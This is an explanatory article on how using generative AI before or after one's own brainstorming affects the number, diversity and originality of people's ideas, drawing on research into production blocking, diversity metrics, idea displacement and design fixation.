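# Overreliance on generative AI during brainstorming: what happens to people's own ideas when AI comes first

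## Brainstorming, divergent thinking and how ideas are measured

Brainstorming is the practice of producing many ideas about an open problem before judging any of them. People have long done it in groups or alone. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also done it with large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can produce a list of ideas in seconds. People who brainstorm with these programs choose, often without noticing, whether to think first or read the program's ideas first. Researchers have begun to test how that order affects how hard people think, how varied their ideas are, and how well they manage later without help.

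Suppose an organiser in a coastal town has half an hour to plan a campaign against plastic waste. In one scenario, she immediately asks a chatbot for ten ideas and gets a beach clean-up, a refill scheme for cafés, a school poster contest and seven more. She strikes out four, rewords three and adds one of her own about the harbour. In another, she spends the first ten minutes writing down five ideas without the chatbot, including a display on the quay of everything one trawler brought up in its nets in a week. She then asks the chatbot what she has missed.

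In an AI-first session, a person sees or requests AI ideas before producing any of their own. In a human-first session, they use AI only after a period of independent ideation, which means producing ideas on a problem before seeing anyone else's, including an AI's. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared both arrangements in an experiment where 60 people listed arguments for a claim about health. Half could use the language model GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The term "human-first" can cover anything from writing three ideas to working alone for an afternoon.

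### Osborn's method and the trouble with groups

Long before chatbots, people worried that others' ideas might get in the way of their own. The worry grew out of brainstorming, a method that assumes other people's ideas help. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, developed it in the 1930s. His book *Your Creative Power*, as quoted by Buffalo State, describes it as "using the brain to storm a creative problem". He gave groups four rules: hold back criticism, welcome wild ideas, go for quantity, and combine and improve what others have offered. The fourth rule gives the reason for meeting as a group, since one person's remark is supposed to prompt another's idea.

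Osborn recommended group brainstorming as a supplement to thinking alone. Sosa (2020), in *Retrospective and Prospective of the Study of Design Creativity*, reread the 1963 edition of Osborn's *Applied Imagination* and found much that later writers had dropped. Participants were to receive a one-page memo at least two days before the session so that they could sleep on the problem. A leader prepared prompts for when the session slowed down, and the next day everyone was asked for afterthoughts. Osborn called this sequence of individual, group and then individual thinking a "triple attack".

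Psychologists took notice of a bolder claim, that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. The usual test compares a real group with a "nominal group", in which the same number of people work separately and the experimenter pools their ideas and removes duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18, the nominal groups produced more ideas than the real groups. The other four, all with two-person groups, found no difference.

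Diehl and Stroebe then tried to find the cause. People in groups might coast on the efforts of others, fear being judged, or be held back by production blocking, which happens because only one person can speak at a time and everyone else has to wait. The first two explanations accounted for little of the gap. To test the third, the researchers put students in separate rooms, gave each a microphone, and connected the rooms to a display of four lights that showed who was speaking. In 15-minute sessions, the students brainstormed ways to reduce unemployment in Germany.

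| Condition (four people each) | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Talking group in one room | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, wait for the lights, hear the others | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, wait for the lights, hear nobody | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, ignore the lights | 102.67 |
| Working alone, ideas pooled afterwards | 106.00 |

Having to wait to speak roughly halved the number of ideas. There were only three groups in each condition, but the difference was far too large to put down to chance. Hearing the others' ideas made no significant difference. It was less clear why waiting had such a large effect, since people in the real groups talked for only 73% of the time. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with the thinking that would have produced the next one.

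Sosa objects to this whole line of research because four people working in parallel have four times the speaking time of four people taking turns, and because the laboratory groups had no leader, no memo and no afterthoughts. These are fair objections to treating the experiments as a refutation of Osborn. They do less to weaken production blocking as an explanation, because unequal speaking time is close to what the term means, and the groups left a quarter of their time unused.

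The classic brainstorming result applies less to chatbot use than it first seems to, because the harm came from waiting for a turn to speak, and chatbot users don't have to wait. If reading a chatbot's list first is harmful, the harm must have another cause, such as fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example or first idea, often without noticing.

A later experiment is closer to the human-first arrangement, except that people worked alone and then with colleagues instead of a chatbot. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) had 44 product design students invent products for the student market. In the team version, four people worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid version, they worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Every student did both, on different problems. Hybrid groups produced an average of 28.45 ideas,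 compared with 11.82 for teams. Student raters also said they were more likely to buy the hybrid groups' products, rating them 4.93 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.58 for the teams' products.

Girotra and colleagues cared more about a group's best few ideas than about its average, because a company would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 decent ones. If each idea is a random draw from a pool of varying quality, the best draw improves with the number of draws and the pool's average quality, and usually with how much the quality varies. The five best hybrid ideas averaged 6.20 for purchase intent, against 5.30 for the teams. But a group also has to recognise its best ideas, and both hybrid groups and teams did this badly. The five ideas that hybrid groups picked as their best averaged 4.95, barely above the average for all their ideas.

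According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, an earlier draft of the study reported the opposite result, that conventional teams beat the hybrid process at producing the best ideas. The published paper supersedes the draft, but the reversal makes the finding about the best ideas less reliable than the finding about the number of ideas, which agrees with decades of other experiments. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing other people's ideas, because nobody had to wait their turn during the ten minutes alone.

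### Divergent and convergent thinking

Producing ideas and choosing among them are different skills, and psychologists test them separately. Divergent thinking is generating many different possible answers to an open question, while convergent thinking is finding the single best answer to a given problem. The distinction goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, and a working session can easily be divided the same way. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams with an AI assistant, gave them 15 minutes for divergent search, 15 minutes for convergent selection and 10 minutes for final review, and varied when the assistant was available.

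The standard test of divergent thinking is the Alternate Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) gave people two minutes to think of uses for each of five objects: a tire, pants, a shoe, a table and a bottle. The instructions allowed silly and impractical answers as long as they were creative; one sample answer was to use the pants as a makeshift flag. They measured convergent thinking with the Remote Associates Test, which has one right answer per item. For example, the answer for "shelf", "log" and "worm" is "book".

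Small changes to the Alternate Uses Task can affect the scores. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) point out that an earlier comparison of people and chatbots gave people 30 seconds per object, instead of the usual two or three minutes, and told them to put quality before quantity. Longer time limits tend to raise originality scores. Sosa raises the larger question of how much a two-minute exercise with a shoe can reveal about design work. The task includes nothing like the coastal-town organiser's budget, harbour or council to persuade, though it does make thousands of answers comparable.

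### Counting and rating ideas

The simplest measure is fluency, the number of distinct ideas a person produces. Repeated ideas have to be removed before counting. Diehl and Stroebe gave this task to an assistant who did not know whether each set of ideas came from a real group or from individuals whose ideas were pooled.

Originality is how uncommon or surprising an idea is, as scored by raters or a trained model. In expert rating, judges who know the field score each idea separately on a fixed scale, and researchers check whether the judges agree before using the scores. The quality of that check varies. Diehl and Stroebe had one assistant rate the ideas on five-point scales and a second re-rate 190 of them. The two came within one point of each other about 95% of the time, though two people choosing numbers at random would do so 52% of the time. Girotra and colleagues collected at least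 20 ratings of business value per idea from a panel of business students, and at least 44 ratings of purchase intent. Kumar and colleagues used no new raters and instead scored originality with a version of the language model GPT-3 that other researchers had trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Fluency, the number of ideas a person produces, affects the other scores. Someone who writes 20 ideas is more likely to have a rare one than someone who writes five, so total scores reward quantity. Carolus and colleagues consider this a serious problem when people are compared with AI, which doesn't tire. Averaging the scores of a person's ideas removes the advantage but hides how good the best ones were. In the earlier comparison that Carolus and colleagues set out to repeat, chatbots beat people on average originality,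 but the best human ideas equalled or surpassed the chatbots' best.

### Measuring how different ideas are

Originality describes a single idea, while diversity describes a set of ideas. Individual diversity is how much one person's ideas differ from each other, and collective diversity is how much the ideas of many people differ from each other. Raters could judge both by comparing ideas in pairs, but 10 ideas make 45 pairs and 1,000 ideas make 499,500, so researchers usually use a computer.

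To compare ideas by computer, researchers first convert each one into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

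The usual formula for the diversity of a set is then:

**diversity = 1 − mean pairwise similarity**

Suppose the organiser has three ideas, and the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so the diversity is 0.4.

Common variants of this measure can give different results. Kumar and colleagues take the median of the pairwise distances instead of the mean. In the example above, both give 0.4. If the last similarity falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the mean rises to 0.5, while the median stays at 0.4. For collective diversity, they drew seven ideas at a time from different participants, 150 times, and measured how far apart the ideas in each draw were. To measure how closely people's ideas followed the AI's, Qin and colleagues compared weighted counts of shared words instead of embeddings. This method is good at catching copied phrases, but it can treat "refill station" and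 "tap for topping up bottles" as unrelated.

No version of the formula measures how good the ideas are. Kumar and colleagues note that a set of ideas can be diverse even if every idea in it is dull.

### When the measures disagree

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the organiser has two ideas with a similarity of 0.2, so her diversity is 0.8. She then adds a third, which has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Her fluency rises, but the mean similarity also rises to 0.4, so her diversity falls to 0.6 even though she still has both of her original ideas.

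Individual and collective diversity can also differ. For example, she and a colleague might each write three ideas. In one case, both write the same varied list, in which any two different ideas have a similarity of 0.4. In the other, she writes only about the harbour and he writes only about the schools. Ideas on the same theme have a similarity of 0.7, and ideas on different themes have a similarity of 0.2.

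| | Same varied list twice | One theme each |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person | 3 | 3 |
| Individual diversity | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Collective diversity, all six entries | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Different ideas between them | 3 | 6 |

Each person with the shared list looks twice as varied as each person in the other pair, but together they cover a narrower range and have half as many different ideas to take to the council. A rater who scored each idea separately for originality would miss the duplication. Calling either pair "more creative" means little without naming the measure, and the same is true of any claim that AI makes people more or less creative.

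Real data show the same pattern. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared people's and GPT-4's ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. On average, potential customers were more likely to buy the products GPT-4 proposed, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by that measure. Judges found them slightly less novel. The AI ideas were also markedly more similar to one another, which matters little to a firm looking for one product to launch but is a drawback for a firm that wants to see the full range of what it could make.

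## What overreliance means when there is no right answer

Most research on overreliance concerns decisions in which the AI can be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. According to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, the usual definition covers both adopting a wrong output and handing over a task that one should have kept. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, define overreliance as depending on AI outputs more than their accuracy warrants.

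Overreliance is fairly easy to measure when the question has a right answer. A researcher asks people for an answer, shows them the AI's answer and lets them change their minds. The researcher can then count how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

Brainstorming has no right answers. A refill scheme for cafés may be dull or expensive, but it can't be false. So if the coastal-town organiser takes all ten of the chatbot's ideas and adds none, she has accepted no errors. The clause about handing over tasks doesn't help much, because it doesn't specify which tasks she should have kept. More fundamentally, any harm would lie in the ideas missing from her list, and counting the ideas she accepted won't identify them.

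One way to measure overreliance when there is no right answer is to plant errors in the AI's suggestions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships over five days, then did a version of the Alternate Uses Task in which some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. Personalising the chatbot made no difference to how many impossible suggestions they accepted. This method detects when people accept bad suggestions, but a participant who submitted only plausible AI suggestions and no ideas of their own would get a perfect score.

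For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, so that a person has overrelied if they relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted. This is closer to what brainstorming needs, but the organiser could get the usable list she wanted by half past ten and never learn that she had missed her best idea. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still lists measures for generative AI among the field's open problems.

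A definition of overreliance in brainstorming has to compare what people produced with what they would otherwise have produced. Overreliance here means relying on AI so early or so heavily that a person or group loses ideas of value to them. This definition implies that they could have kept those ideas by using AI later or less, with acceptable downsides.

### Displacement

Displacement is the loss of ideas a person would have had alone, because AI ideas took their place. Identifying it means comparing the person's list with the one they would have written unaided, on the same problem and in the same amount of time.

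Suppose the organiser, working alone, would list five ideas: (a) a beach clean-up, (b) a refill scheme for cafés, (c) a quayside display of one trawler's plastic, (d) a collection point for old nets and (e) wooden forks at the chip shop. The chatbot's list includes (a) and (b), plus (x) a school poster contest and (y) a hashtag.

| Arrangement | Ideas she submits | Own ideas lost | Ideas gained from AI |
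|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | a, b, c, d, e | – | – |
| AI-first | a, b, x, y | c, d, e | x, y |
| Human-first | a, b, c, d, e, x | none | x |

Fluency, the number of ideas on a list, doesn't reflect most of this. Her AI-first list is only one idea shorter than the list she would have written alone, but she has lost three ideas and gained two. One more suggestion from the chatbot would make the lists equally long. Human-first also has a drawback, since she never gets the hashtag.

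Nobody can observe both the list she would write after reading the chatbot's ideas and the list she would write without them. She can't forget the chatbot's ideas after reading them, and if she writes her own list first, she no longer comes to the problem fresh. Giving her a second problem wouldn't help, because ideas about plastic waste can't be matched with ideas about, say, library opening hours.

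A writer who has seen an AI suggestion could say what she thinks she would have written without it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people about this after they had written about a short story with an AI suggestion in view, and 28 said their answer would have been different without it. But the participants were guessing, because they hadn't written a version without the suggestion.

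Another option is to simulate the missing work. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did this for programming in *Offloading Score*. They replaced each AI-assisted step with the steps an average user would have needed without AI. If a job takes *n* steps with the tool and *m* without, the score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, so a job that takes six steps instead of ten scores 0.4. Human judges found more than 85% of the simulated steps plausible. This works less well for ideas, because an idea like the trawler display is worth having partly because an average user wouldn't think of it.

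The remaining option is random assignment, in which researchers assign many people by chance to work alone or AI-first. The two groups will be alike on average, so the people working alone show roughly what the AI-first group would have produced unaided. Suppose 30 in every 100 people working alone propose something like the trawler display, against 10 in every 100 working AI-first. Leaving sampling error aside, working AI-first kept at least 20 in every 100 people from proposing that idea when they would have proposed it alone. The figure could be as high as 30, because the 10 who did propose it may all be people who would not have done so alone.

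So even a perfect experiment gives only a range for displacement, and doesn't identify the people who lost the idea. Ideas that only one person in a thousand would have are also hard to measure this way, and they may be the ones most worth keeping. Researchers have to group them into broader themes, such as anything to do with the harbour, or use the diversity measures instead.

### Use, justified reliance and copying

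Using AI isn't in itself overreliance. The human-first organiser uses the chatbot and loses nothing. Heavy reliance can also be justified if the lost ideas had no value for the task or if keeping them would have taken more effort than they were worth.

Copying an AI's ideas is also different from letting them displace your own. The organiser could write five ideas of her own, then paste in the chatbot's poster contest word for word without losing any of them. Or she could reject everything on the chatbot's list and still find that she can now think only of contests and clean-ups.

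Welzel and Vincent similarly use "adoption" for AI wording, structure, meaning or tone that ends up in a person's text, and reserve "overreliance" for adoption that demonstrably does harm. They worry about adoption when writers don't notice it, when it defeats the purpose of the task, or when the text misrepresents what its author thinks.

Their experiment also gives a reason to be careful about using resemblance as evidence. They compared every text with the AI's suggestion, including texts by people who had never seen it. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.642 for people who hadn't seen the suggestion and 0.676 for people who had. The difference wasn't significant, and most of the resemblance came from writing about the same story.

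### The crowding-out argument

The case against AI-first brainstorming rests on four premises:

1. Early AI ideas change what people go on to think of.
2. People lose some ideas as a result.
3. The lost ideas, or the practice of producing them, had value.
4. Later effort does not recover them.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, offer a reason to believe the first premise. In their "human bottleneck" framework, many limits on innovation lie in how people think and deal with one another, and they ask whether AI eases or worsens each one. They expect careless use to worsen fixation. Language models tend to produce typical ideas, and once people have read them, those ideas come to mind so readily that they block others the reader could have reached. AI can ease the fear of being judged, because people will type things into a chatbot that they wouldn't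 say in a meeting. Early AI use could therefore block some people's ideas while helping others express theirs. The framework synthesizes earlier research, much of it on human examples rather than AI output, so it explains how these effects could arise more than it measures them.

People and chatbots may simply think of the same obvious things, so the organiser might have proposed a beach clean-up without the AI. Welzel and Vincent's results don't rule this out. People's wording and sentence structure moved detectably towards the AI's when it supplied a complete answer to an analytical question, but only their emotional tone did when it supplied bullet points for a creative task. A better test would randomly assign people to see AI ideas or not, then compare only the ideas they added themselves.

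The second premise needs separate support, because a change of direction isn't necessarily a loss. Someone who reads "school poster contest" might think of a sculpture made from bottle tops, an idea they would never have had alone.

*Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), an experiment with 24 people, offers a little evidence that groups lose ideas when an AI takes part. Groups of three produced significantly fewer ideas of their own with an AI, but the quality of the brainstorming didn't change significantly. With so few people, a modest change in quality could easily go unnoticed. The drop in human ideas may also overstate the loss, because if the AI has already listed an idea, nobody needs to write it down again and the group still has it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to check whether ideas that are common among unaided groups appear anywhere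 in the combined human and AI list.

### What human ideas are still for

The objection to the third premise is that the lost ideas were worse than the ones that replaced them. Customers preferred GPT-4's product ideas to human ones, which supports the objection. Smoother writing doesn't explain the preference, because customers' interest in buying barely changed when Terwiesch and colleagues had AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style.

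An experiment published in August 2026 makes the objection stronger. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, set three problems: improving the food in a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive staff parties, and helping society save water. Each solution had to be 50 to 100 words long. The researchers compared four arrangements, with 100 to 102 solutions from each for every problem:

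- two copies of GPT-4 with different roles, one writing a solution and the other criticising and scoring it, until the score reached 10 out of 10
- two copies of GPT-4 that both criticised and rewrote
- one copy of GPT-4 answering once
- two people working together in an online chatroom

The AI pairs typically needed about four exchanges. The 102 human pairs came from a British university's volunteer pool in December 2023. Three trained judges rated all 1,212 solutions.

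Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. A single copy of GPT-4 did so on the two workplace problems but not on the water-saving task. On usefulness, only the single copy did significantly better than the human pairs in the staff party task, but all three AI arrangements did in the water-saving task, where the pair with different roles did best.

These results undermine any defense of human ideas that assumes they are better on average. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the gap has probably grown. But the experiment is weaker evidence about displacement than its title suggests. The human baseline was a pair, whereas displacement is measured against one person thinking alone. The AI pairs also had to keep revising until they reached a top score, while the human pairs could stop when they liked. Each pair submitted one solution per problem, and each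 solution was rated separately, so the ratings can't show whether 100 AI solutions were more varied than 100 human ones.

None of the tasks depended on knowing a particular place, either. De Freitas and colleagues think AI will take longest to acquire this kind of knowledge. They point to "lead users", whose needs are so unusual that existing products don't meet them, so they have had to improvise. Much of what these people know comes from practice, and they may never have put it into words, so a model trained on text is unlikely to have learned it.

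*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this view. In ten workshops with 54 participants, AI help improved teams' assessments of a companion chatbot but not of a system for allocating kidneys. Two cases can't establish that specialist knowledge made the difference. The organiser could tell the chatbot about the trawler, and it might then suggest something excellent, but she would have to think of the trawler first.

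Human ideas may also add variety, though variety is worth little if the unusual ideas are bad. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this with college application essays, unusual uses for a brick and a knife, and advice to a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. They measured how far each human response was from the clusters of AI responses. Crushing a brick to make dye, for example, is far from using it to build things or weigh them down. The researchers looked at nine outcomes, including rated originality and the essay writers' later college grades. Responses further from the AI clusters did better on five outcomes and about equally well on the other four. In a further test with the brick, human responses still went beyond the combined output of 66 models.

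This is good evidence that AI leaves out more than the worst of human thinking. However, Moon and colleagues compared these responses with other human responses, so the outcomes don't show that the responses were better than the AI's. The study also doesn't establish that these are the ideas people lose when they read AI suggestions first.

With effort, organisations can also get varied ideas from AI. Terwiesch and colleagues told a model to answer as a series of random personas, and its ideas scored 0.757 for diversity, compared with 0.773 for people's ideas. When they increased the pool of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the human idea that was hardest to match, that distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. A company can generate 1,000 ideas and sort them, but someone who asks a chatbot for ten gets little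 of that benefit.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people's first ideas varied widely, while models' first ideas clustered together, more tightly in newer models. After the first idea, a single person and a single run of a model moved into new categories at almost the same rate. Much of the variety in human ideas may therefore come from many people starting in different places, and an AI-first session gives them all a similar start.

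Research proposals show a similar gap. According to *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents often chose the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same approaches. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that the typical AI proposal combined a prominent technique with something closely related, whereas people more often fixed one specific weakness. These comparisons show that the human ideas are different, but an approach that no AI agent proposed isn't necessarily a good one, so its quality has to be judged separately.

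Skill and ownership don't depend on whose ideas are better. De Freitas and colleagues worry that junior staff who never do the early work won't develop the judgement to notice when AI output is poor. Finding out whether that happens requires tests without AI. On ownership, the teams in the impact-assessment workshops valued coming up with ideas themselves and preferred AI to do the tedious parts of the process. A judge who scores ideas one at a time can't record that preference, but it may matter a good deal to an organiser who needs volunteers to carry out the plan.

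### Whether lost ideas come back

Even if early AI use displaces good ideas, the loss might not last. The organiser could still think of the trawler on her way home past the harbour. Osborn allowed for such late ideas by asking for afterthoughts. A colleague might also suggest the trawler, so the campaign would still get the idea even if she never thought of it.

De Freitas and colleagues are less hopeful. They report that once people are fixed on a line of thought, telling them to make their ideas more diverse has almost no effect, although the same instruction works on language models. They connect this with research suggesting that trying not to think of something keeps it in mind. This is a reason to doubt quick fixes within a session, but it is little evidence about the effect of a night's sleep.

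Experiments on timing are relevant to the fourth premise only if they give AI-first participants a fair chance to catch up. A direct test would give these participants a second period without AI, perhaps the next day, and check whether their lists catch up with those of people who had the same amount of time but thought alone first.

### Hard cases

Suppose the organiser has already written down the wooden forks, then reads about the refill scheme and drops her idea because the scheme is better. She had the idea and judged it, so there is no displacement. It's different if she read about the refill scheme first and the forks never occurred to her. She has still lost nothing she needed if she only needs one proposal and the refill scheme is better, but she has lost an option she needed if the council wants a range. Her satisfaction with the refill scheme is weak evidence either way, because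 she can't compare it with an idea she never had.

The chatbot might instead list the beach clean-up before she gets to it. She would have proposed it anyway, so her list is the same. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that counting agreement as reliance confuses people who followed the AI with people who already thought the same. She has still missed a little practice. If every session went this way, the better word would be "overdependence", their term for a lasting habit of using the system in place of one's own judgement and learning.

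AI can't displace the ideas of someone who is truly stuck, because they have none. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* recommends that AI offer hints instead of solutions early on, and that it start the exchange only when people are fixated or have run out of ideas. It is hard to tell when that has happened, because someone who has been silent for two minutes may be about to have a good idea. A fair comparison would therefore include everything the person would have produced without AI in the time available.

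An experienced copywriter who needs one decent slogan by noon doesn't need nine others or more practice. If asking AI first gets her the slogan sooner, she has good reason to rely on it heavily. Padmakumar and colleagues likewise argue that the right amount of reliance depends on the user's goal. In their study of 40 developers, those who handed more of the work to AI generally understood their code less well, but some who handed over a lot understood it well because they were using the tool to learn.

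The copywriter's agency may see things differently. If all its writers start from similar AI suggestions, its clients may end up with similar slogans, even though each writer saves an hour. A trainee who works the same way may also miss the practice that taught the copywriter to tell a decent slogan from a poor one.

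## Fixation: how an early suggestion steers the search for ideas

Whether people lose ideas by reading a suggestion first depends partly on how they search for ideas. Psychologists had a theory of that search, and decades of experiments on how examples disrupt it, well before anyone brainstormed with a chatbot.

### Searching memory for ideas

Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *How the group affects the mind*, proposed a model called Search for Ideas in Associative Memory (SIAM). Associative memory is memory in which thinking of one thing brings related things to mind. In the model, people search this memory again and again, and each search runs as follows:

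1. The person forms a cue from the problem and whatever else is on their mind, such as "plastic" and "harbour".
2. The cue activates a region of memory, such as boats, nets and the quay.
3. The person combines pieces of this knowledge into ideas, which come quickly because the material is already active.
4. Eventually an attempt produces nothing. The person forms a new cue and searches again, or gives up after too many failures.

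Nijstad and Stroebe argue that waiting for a turn to speak makes it harder for people to activate knowledge and to produce ideas from it. Other people's ideas, however, help activate knowledge. A suggestion can therefore lead someone to ideas they would have missed, or it can replace a search that was already going well.

Both can happen to the coastal-town organiser, as an example with invented numbers shows. She has ten minutes. Finding a new region takes her two minutes, and each idea from an active region takes one. Without the chatbot, she finds the waterfront (the beach clean-up, the trawler display and the collection point for nets), then the shops (the refill scheme and the wooden forks). That takes nine minutes, so she doesn't have time to reach the schools, where she could have had four ideas. Reading the chatbot's "school poster contest" would take her there at once. The table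 counts only her own ideas.

| When she reads the suggestion | Waterfront | Shops | Schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| At the start | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| After her first waterfront idea | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| When she runs dry at minute nine | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The suggestion raises her total whenever it comes. The gain is largest when it comes at the start, as in an AI-first session, but she then loses both ideas about the shops. A suggestion in mid-search also makes her lose a waterfront idea, because she spends two minutes getting back to her earlier train of thought. She keeps all the ideas she would have had alone only when the suggestion comes late.

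These losses come from lack of time, so a longer session would make up for them. Fixation would add a further loss, because the topic already on her mind would make other topics harder to think of. If she took four minutes instead of two to move on from the schools, the early suggestion would leave her with two waterfront ideas instead of three.

Memory research supports both halves of this account. In a recall experiment with 195 young adults, Cornell and colleagues (2024) found that people remembered significantly more items with the hints that a computer model ranked best than with those it ranked worst. The best hints led people into a part of memory they hadn't yet searched. In simulations described in *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, brainstorming groups could reach ideas that people working alone were less likely to have.

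But hints can also hinder recall. People who have memorised a list recall fewer of its other items when they are shown some of them as hints. Psychologists call this part-list cueing, and Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's *Search of associative memory* (1981) reproduced it in a computer simulation. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) explain it as competition, with the items shown blocking the rest. They also describe similar blocking on the Remote Associates Test, where the answer for "apple", "house" and "family" is "tree". People did worse on such items if they had recently studied "apple pie", "housewarming" and "family secret".

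### What fixation is, and what resembles it

The engineer David Jansson and the psychologist Steven Smith introduced the term "design fixation" in 1991. Crilly and Cardoso's *Where next for fixation* (2017) quotes their definition of it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer comes up with. Fixation is easy to confuse with several other effects of seeing an example.

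Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a later estimate. For example, people who have just seen a high number tend to guess higher. Anchoring moves a judgement along a scale, whereas fixation affects which ideas come to mind. In everyday speech, people often say a team has "anchored" on its first idea when they mean it has fixated.

Inspiration means taking something from an example and developing it into a new idea, as when a poster contest brings to mind a sculpture made from bottle tops. Plain copying means knowingly reusing what one has seen.

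Fixation and copying are hard to tell apart from the finished ideas alone, but an experiment by Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, separates them. They showed people examples whose shared features all had to do with hostility. The people's own creations then contained hostile features that they could not have copied, because none of the examples had them. The examples had apparently activated a whole region of memory, much as SIAM would predict. A check for copied phrases would miss this kind of influence from a chatbot.

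Fixation can cause displacement, but people can also lose ideas by running out of time or stopping early.

### The founding experiments

Jansson and Smith gave student designers practical problems, such as designing a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some also received a picture of an existing solution. These students produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs resembled the picture more. According to Smith and colleagues, people reproduced unsuitable features, even ones the instructions told them to avoid. If the example measuring cup lacked an overflow device, their own designs tended to lack one too. Professional designers also conformed to the examples.

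These designers were solving a practical problem, so they may have stuck to the example because it was a working answer. Smith and colleagues avoided this possibility by asking psychology students to invent toys, or creatures for an uninhabited planet like Earth. In their first experiment, 94 students did both tasks, with 20 minutes for each. Half first looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example toys all involved a ball, electronics and vigorous activity, and the example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. For each student, the researchers calculated the share of drawings that had each feature, then averaged those shares. For toys, the average was 35% with examples and 22% without. For creatures, it was 24% with examples and 11% without. Students in both groups drew about three toys and three creatures each, so the examples changed what they drew without reducing the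 number of drawings.

A second experiment, with 91 students, separated some of the examples from the task with 23 minutes of other work. For creatures, the gap between students who had seen examples and those who hadn't was 0.23 without the delay and 0.16 with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The students may have assumed they were supposed to produce something similar. To test this, Smith and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they told some students that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from them as possible. They told others that the examples were among the best ideas so far and asked for more like them. Each group had 20 students.

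| Group | Creatures drawn | Average share with the examples' features |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.55 | 0.16 |
| Examples, usual instructions | 3.65 | 0.25 |
| Examples, "be different" | 3.90 | 0.33 |
| Examples, "do the same" | 4.10 | 0.44 |

The warning didn't help. Students who tried to be different still drew significantly more of the examples' features than students who had seen no examples. They also scored higher than students given the usual instructions, but that difference could easily be chance. Asking students to imitate the examples raised the score further, so they weren't already doing it on purpose. One of the three authors scored the drawings, but a second rater largely agreed, and most students had labelled the parts. Someone who reads a chatbot's list and decides to ignore it therefore can't assume they will succeed.

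Taking on an example's features doesn't necessarily make the work as a whole less creative. In *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, Marsh and colleagues (1996) found that people conformed to the examples in all three experiments. But they found no sign that the examples had held people back in total output, the elaborateness of the designs or the features that the examples didn't share. People who give an animal the examples' four legs and tail may still be inventive with the rest of it.

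In *Collaborative fixation*, Kohn and Smith (2010) studied fixation in brainstorming. According to The Psychologist, undergraduates spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. Some saw the ideas of three other group members in a chat window. Others worked alone, and the researchers pooled their ideas afterwards. The pooled lists contained more ideas and covered more categories than the chat groups' lists. This setup resembles chatbot use more closely than Diehl and Stroebe's experiments do, because people typing into a chat window don't have to wait for a turn.

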